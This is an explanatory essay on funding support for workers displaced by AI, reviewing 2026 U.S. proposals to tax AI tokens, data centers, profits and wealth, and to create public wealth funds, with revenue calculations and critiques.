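One objection to relying on cash is that people value work for more than the income. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey in which 12,000 Americans imagined a future where robots did almost every job better and more cheaply than people. About 67% thought this would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, and 21% thought it would be mostly good because people could pursue what mattered to them.

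Respondents were more divided on how people should get an income in such a future. About 39% chose a public program that would pay wages to anyone who wanted a job, 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult, and 24% weren't sure. Only 6% wanted no general assistance. Most respondents presumably had never lived comfortably without a job, so their answers may reflect present-day attitudes more than how they would feel in that future.

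In an experiment in a refugee camp, some people got jobs and others got only cash. Those with jobs gained more in psychological wellbeing, and two thirds of them were willing to keep working for a while without pay. But refugees in a camp have few other ways to fill their time, and people with hobbies, friends and freedom to travel might miss work less.

Age also matters. Another study that Dynan and colleagues cite found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with life when they retired, while people who retired from a job felt about the same as before. The researchers thought this was because nobody expects a retired person to work. Early retirement might therefore suit a 62-year-old accountant who can't find another job, but a 35-year-old with the same income could still feel like a failure.

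## Bills and proposals for taxing and sharing AI income

The cash trials didn't have to raise taxes to fund their payments, but a national program would. In 2026, American politicians, research groups and at least one AI company proposed raising the money from AI or from the people who own it. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from water fees for data centers to a tax on layoffs. Congress hasn't enacted any of the federal proposals in the table. Its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

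| Proposal | What it would tax | Who would owe the tax | Trigger | Who would get the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative Greg Casar's bill | AI sales, or the value of the tokens processed | AI companies | Rate rises with unemployment | A public jobs program |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan | Data centers' electricity, plus profits, capital gains and wealth | Technology companies and the rich | None | Health care, education, a job guarantee and unemployment insurance |
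| Senator Ron Wyden's plan | Data centers' receipts | Data-center operators | None | Undecided, with priority for people harmed by AI |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | Half of each AI company, paid in shares | Companies with over $200 million a year in AI receipts | None | All residents, through payments and services |
| OpenAI's paper | Large capital gains, profits and perhaps automated labor | Investors and companies | Preset thresholds, for extra benefits only | Social programs, and citizens through a fund |
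| The Windfall Trust's plan | Profits of the largest multinationals | Those companies | None | National governments |

Ramzanali argues that AI has generated little tax revenue so far. The leading developers pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, which sell much of the equipment and computing power behind AI, are very profitable, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, not all of them related to AI.

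### The token-tax bill

Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on August 6, 2026. The bill went to two committees, and the House hasn't voted on it.

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* would require an AI company to calculate its tax in two ways and pay the larger amount. According to a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, the starting rates are 2% of the market value of the tokens that the company's models process and 3% of its revenue from AI services, including some dealings with related companies. Suppose a company earns $10 billion from AI services but processes tokens worth $20 billion, because it gives many away or uses them itself. The tax would be $400 million based on tokens and $300 million based on revenue, so the company would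 pay $400 million. A company would pay the token-based amount only if its tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its revenue.

Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that the double test stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), point out that different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. That would make a tax of a fixed amount per token unworkable. The difference matters less for a tax on the tokens' value, since twice as many tokens at half the price are worth the same, but officials would still have to assign a price to tokens that nobody bought.

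A tax on revenue also applies to companies that make no profit. A 3% tax on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion would have cost the company up to $510 million and nearly doubled its operating loss, unless it raised its prices.

The starting rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and both rates rise when it is higher. The bill measures unemployment using U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care, construction and local news. The jobs would have to be full-time, with health insurance comparable to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

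Up to a fifth of the money could pay for training, but Casar thinks training alone would be like "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". Other members of Congress are more confident in training. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a national board to support training and education. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that two House members would give employers a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year.

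Open-weight models are the weakest point of Casar's tax. A firm that runs one on its own servers doesn't buy access from anyone. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that the firm itself would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. But if a law firm hired fewer associates after installing such a model, the IRS would have to show why. A higher tax rate would give more firms a reason to switch to open-weight models.

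### Taxing data centers

Data centers are easier to locate than tokens, and Warren (2026), in *Why We Need to Tax AI*, proposes taxing the electricity they use but doesn't give a rate. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $88 million. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax of this kind.

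Utilities already measure the electricity they sell, but as Wamhoff and colleagues note, they may not monitor power that a data center generates on site. An electricity tax is also a poor way to replace lost wage taxes. If a new model drafts contracts with half the electricity, it can replace just as many paralegals, but the tax on it raises half as much.

Wyden would tax data-center operators on their receipts instead. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggests a low single-digit rate and promises draft legislation in the fall. A company running its own models in its own data center has no receipts from it, so the staff would set minimum receipts, based on costs, for the largest operators and their biggest customers. If a data center costs $3 billion a year to run, including part of its construction cost, and the rules add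 a 20% markup, its minimum receipts would be $3.6 billion. A 2% tax on that amount would raise $72 million.

Wyden would also stop companies from deducting the full cost of new data-center equipment immediately. The staff expect the largest cloud companies to spend about $700 billion on data centers in 2026. If all of it qualified for the deduction and the companies had enough profit to use it, they would save $147 billion in tax at once. Spreading the deductions evenly over five years would cut the first year's saving to $29 billion. The government would collect $118 billion more that year but give it all back over the next four. At 5% interest, the delay is worth only about $13 billion to the government.

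### What a modest levy would raise

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel (2026) cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in 2027. The table applies three tax rates to that amount, assuming the tax doesn't reduce spending. It compares the revenue with the $1.99 trillion federal deficit in fiscal 2026 and the $3.24 trillion cost of paying 270 million adults $12,000 a year.

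| Tax rate | Revenue | Part of the deficit | Part of the basic income | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $42 billion | 2.1% | 1.3% | $156 |
| 10% | $140 billion | 7.0% | 4.3% | $519 |
| 100% | $1.4 trillion | 70% | 43% | $5,185 |

Michel is right that no AI tax could close the deficit or pay for a basic income at this level of spending. Even the revenue in the 3% row is probably more than Casar's tax would raise, because much of the $1.4 trillion would presumably go to building data centers rather than buying AI services.

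But few sponsors claim that an AI tax would do either of those things. If the levy raised the full $42 billion, it could pay a million displaced workers $42,000 each, the generous level of support in the Yale Budget Lab's study. At the modest level of $5,500, it could support 7.6 million people. It could instead fund about 525,000 public jobs at $80,000 each, including benefits. A small levy could therefore pay for a good deal of adjustment support if displacement stayed moderate. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, the generous payments would cost about ten times what the levy raised.

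### Objections to taxing AI itself

Casar, writing in The American Prospect, wants the tax both to slow job losses and to pay for new jobs. Gordon and Patel, of the Tax Policy Center, reply that these aims conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use raises little money. Suppose a task costs $100 if a person does it and $30 if AI does. A 3% tax raises the cost of AI to $30.90, so the employer still automates. Only a tax above 233% would make AI more expensive than the person, and then the government would collect nothing from that task. At its starting rates, Casar's tax would raise money but save few jobs.

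It would also replace little of the tax the government loses on wages. If an employer replaced the worker on $150,000 in the earlier example with $30,000 of AI services, the tax would raise $900, compared with the $47,684 the government had been collecting on the salary.

Michel objects that most AI is a business input, so the tax would build up as products passed from one company to another. If a developer sells access to a model for $100 and a software firm resells it with extra features for $200, each might owe 3%. Together they would pay $9, while a company that did everything itself would pay $6. Treasury rules could prevent this by crediting the tax already paid, as a value-added tax does. Without that credit, the tax would favor the largest companies.

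In response to economists who prefer a corporate tax, Casar argues that an AI tax grows with the problem, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. This is a reasonable argument about who should pay for displaced workers, but it is less convincing about revenue. At fiscal 2026 levels, each percentage point of the corporate tax rate brings in roughly $18 billion, so increasing the rate from 21% to a little over 23% would raise about as much as the 3% levy.

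Michel also expects AI development to move abroad. How much would move depends on what the government taxes. Companies could avoid a tax on American data centers by building in Canada, but moving wouldn't spare them a tax on sales to American customers, provided the government can collect it from foreign sellers. Wyden's staff think the demand for data centers is too strong for a small tax to matter. They have decided to tax data centers in space but haven't settled how to treat foreign ones that serve Americans.

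### Taxing profits, gains and fortunes

Gordon and Patel would rather strengthen taxes on all capital income. They worry that a narrow AI tax would create a "fiscal illusion", in which legislators believe they have solved a budget problem that is much larger than AI.

Wamhoff and colleagues describe several ways to tax large capital gains. Congress could tax them at the same rates as wages and stop heirs from escaping tax on gains made before the owner's death. Wyden's existing bill would tax the richest people each year on the rise in value of shares they could easily sell. At the current top rate of 23.8%, Anthropic's seven founders would owe about $33 billion in the first year if their shares, worth $139 billion at the offering price, were nearly all gain. They would owe that sum only once, and could reduce it by giving shares to charity first. A yearly tax on gains also needs rules for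 years when prices fall.

Warren would add a wealth tax. The op-ed gives no rate, but a 2% tax on only the shares and mutual funds of the richest 0.1% of households would raise up to $266 billion a year, six times as much as the 3% AI levy. Actual revenue would be lower because owners would move or undervalue assets. Wamhoff and colleagues accept that such reforms face technical and legal challenges, and want a stronger corporate tax as a backup.

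Michel denies that capital is taxed lightly. The corporate tax and the top tax on dividends together take 39.8% of a company's profit, compared with a top rate of 40.8% on labor income. But a founder who never sells avoids the shareholder's part of that tax, and the ITEP and Warren proposals are meant to close that gap.

If a country acts alone, its companies may report their profits elsewhere. The Windfall Trust proposes building on a plan that over 140 countries backed through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The plan includes a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals, which the Windfall Trust would raise to perhaps 25%. It estimates that this would bring in at least $400 billion a year worldwide, compared with the OECD's estimate of $155 billion to $190 billion for the 15% minimum.

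The other part lets countries tax foreign companies that sell to their residents. The plan treats any profit above 10% of sales as surplus and assigns a quarter of it to the countries where the customers are. An AI company with sales of $100 billion and a profit of $40 billion would have a surplus of $30 billion. A country with 5% of the sales could tax $375 million of that and would collect $75 million at a 20% rate. The Windfall Trust suggests raising the share from a quarter to as much as half, which would bring in up to $150 million. Countries that use AI but own little of it would gain most.

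US objections have stalled the second part. The minimum tax is going ahead without applying to American multinationals, so most of the leading AI companies would be exempt. The Windfall Trust calls its plan a long-term strategy and expects companies to split themselves up to stay below the thresholds.

### How a public wealth fund could get its shares

A public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public spending or go to residents. A government that wants such a fund to own part of the AI industry has to acquire shares from AI companies or their shareholders.

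A public fund could buy shares in AI companies at the market price, but earlier investors would keep everything they had gained. If the government borrowed $1 trillion for the purchase and the shares lost half their value, it would owe $1 trillion against shares worth $500 billion. Using tax revenue avoids the debt but leaves less money for other spending. Contributions from the companies cost taxpayers nothing, but unless they are compulsory, the companies decide how much the public gets. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" financed by technology companies, according to Faivre and Cen.

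Companies could also pay a tax in new shares. Sanders released the most ambitious version on June 18, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, which would own half the company. The company would lose no cash, but its existing owners' stake would halve. The tax would cover makers of large models as well as many chip, data-center and robotics businesses. Some companies would have to split off their AI business first.

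Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, about $1,000 for every American. It isn't clear where the cash would come from. Nvidia's profit was about $120 billion in its last fiscal year, so half of it would cover about a sixth of the payout, and Anthropic roughly breaks even. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to make payments. If it sold none, most of the money would have to come from elsewhere in the budget until AI profits grew enormously.

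The bill would also make it expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the government an equal number for free. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center that is worth what it cost. The company is now worth $1,010 billion, and private owners hold half, or $505 billion. The new investors own $10 billion of that, which leaves the earlier private owners with $495 billion, down from $500 billion. They would gain only if the data center were worth more than $20 billion. Established companies could avoid this loss by paying for the data center out of profits, because the government would then bear half the cost. Young companies that depend on selling shares would not have that option.

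Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes a slower version that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once suggested. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own 22% of such a company after 10 years and half after about 27.

Because the government would receive the shares as payment instead of buying them, it couldn't lose money on them. But a fund that held only AI companies would still be a risky source of income. If AI shares fell by half, Sanders's proposed payment would fall to about $500, just as capital gains tax receipts collapsed. A fund spread across the whole stock market would be steadier, though it would gain less if AI companies did far better than the rest. Either fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. At a 5% payout,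 a basic income of $12,000 per adult would need a fund of about $65 trillion, or twice the country's annual GDP.

### Who would control the fund

Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and appoint as many company directors as those shares allowed. The president would choose the commissioners, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or poor performance. The directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of the company's profits.

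Supporters see this control as a main benefit of the bill. To the libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), it amounts to a new regulatory regime for the industry. (The headline refers to a monthly payment, but $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year, far more than the fund's payout.)

The public would also have conflicting interests as an owner. A director who stopped a company from selling software that replaced accountants would protect jobs but reduce everyone's payment. Voters who relied on the payment might oppose safety rules that cut AI profits. A fund could avoid running companies by holding non-voting shares, as Amazon and Google do at Anthropic. It would collect the same income but give up the influence that Sanders wants. Voters would still have a reason to protect AI profits.

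### What OpenAI proposes, and what it stands to gain

In a paper published in April 2026, OpenAI suggested that governments rely more on taxing profits, the largest capital gains or lasting returns from AI, and explore taxes on automated labor, according to Fortune (2026). It also proposed pairing these taxes with incentives for firms to keep and retrain workers, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*. Another proposal is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund's money would come from.

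OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The company received more than 400 responses and offered grants of up to $100,000 for research on those ideas.

Some of these ideas would cost OpenAI little at present. A higher corporate tax doesn't affect a company without taxable profits, and a broad tax on capital spreads the cost over every other industry. A fund that bought AI shares would push up their price. Regular payments might also make the public more tolerant of automation. But a tax on automated labor would hurt OpenAI's sales, and Altman's share levy would apply to OpenAI itself. Gardels thinks readers should be wary of the company's motives but take the proposal seriously. Osmonbekov reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Fortune asked whether they supported the taxes and public stakes proposed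 in Congress.

Two of the organizations backing Casar's bill also have an interest in it, because they are unions of teachers and public employees that might gain members from a public jobs program. Ramzanali, whose list of taxes doesn't recommend any particular one, endorsed the bill too.

### Act now, on a trigger, or later

Bunn and Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026), consider forecasts of mass displacement speculative and argue for waiting. If AI produces large profits, existing taxes will collect some of them. Loudoun County in Virginia, for example, lowered residents' taxes in 2025 partly because data centers paid so much property tax. Bunn and Muresianu would improve ordinary unemployment insurance rather than create a program for AI layoffs that would require proof of what caused each one. In Long's calculation for ITIF,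 revenue in dollars would fall only if labor's share of income dropped very fast, which also supports waiting.

Waiting to legislate is risky because legislators have often been slow to respond even after the damage shows. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that the United States had neither a corporate nor a personal income tax when industrialization created its first great fortunes. Faivre and Cen note that tax bills have an advantage over most other AI legislation because the Senate can pass them with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Opponents can block most other bills unless 60 senators support them.

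Some proposals use a preset trigger as a compromise: legislators agree on a response in advance, but it starts only if a statistic crosses a threshold. The tax rates in Casar's proposal rise with unemployment. According to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026), Senator Brian Schatz's office has described a draft bill with an automatic government response if unemployment exceeds 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. OpenAI's paper recommends expanding unemployment benefits and wage insurance when job losses from AI pass set levels, according to Particle News.

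The unemployment rate is easy to measure, but it can miss the harm that AI does. A lawyer who loses a $150,000 job and takes one at $100,000 isn't unemployed, and neither is a graduate who goes back to college because nobody is hiring. Any recession also raises the rate, so a rise can be mistaken for harm from AI. Expanding public jobs and benefits would still make sense then, because people need them in any recession, but raising a tax on AI during a financial crisis makes less sense. The government could instead borrow to expand the programs immediately and raise the tax later.

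A trigger based on labor's share of income would match the revenue problem more closely. But that share reached a record low in 2026, mostly because of a decline that began long before generative AI, so it might already have fallen below a threshold set a few years ago, mainly for reasons other than AI.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports Casar's bill, argues that acting now is safe because the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job loss are wrong. That is true if the predictions are wrong because AI falls short of expectations. But if AI sells very well by making workers more productive, the tax will raise a lot of money from a technology that is helping them, although the low starting rate limits the damage.

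The case for acting early is stronger for some measures than for others. Congress can raise a tax rate in a few months, but a jobs agency takes much longer to build, and a fund that buys shares late pays a price that already includes gains that went to earlier owners. Records of why jobs were lost are also hard to create afterward. Osmonbekov describes two bills that address this. One, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI played a substantial part. The other, from House members, would make large employers disclose such layoffs. Neither bill includes a tax, but without such records it will be hard to work out in 2030 why an employer stopped hiring in 2026.
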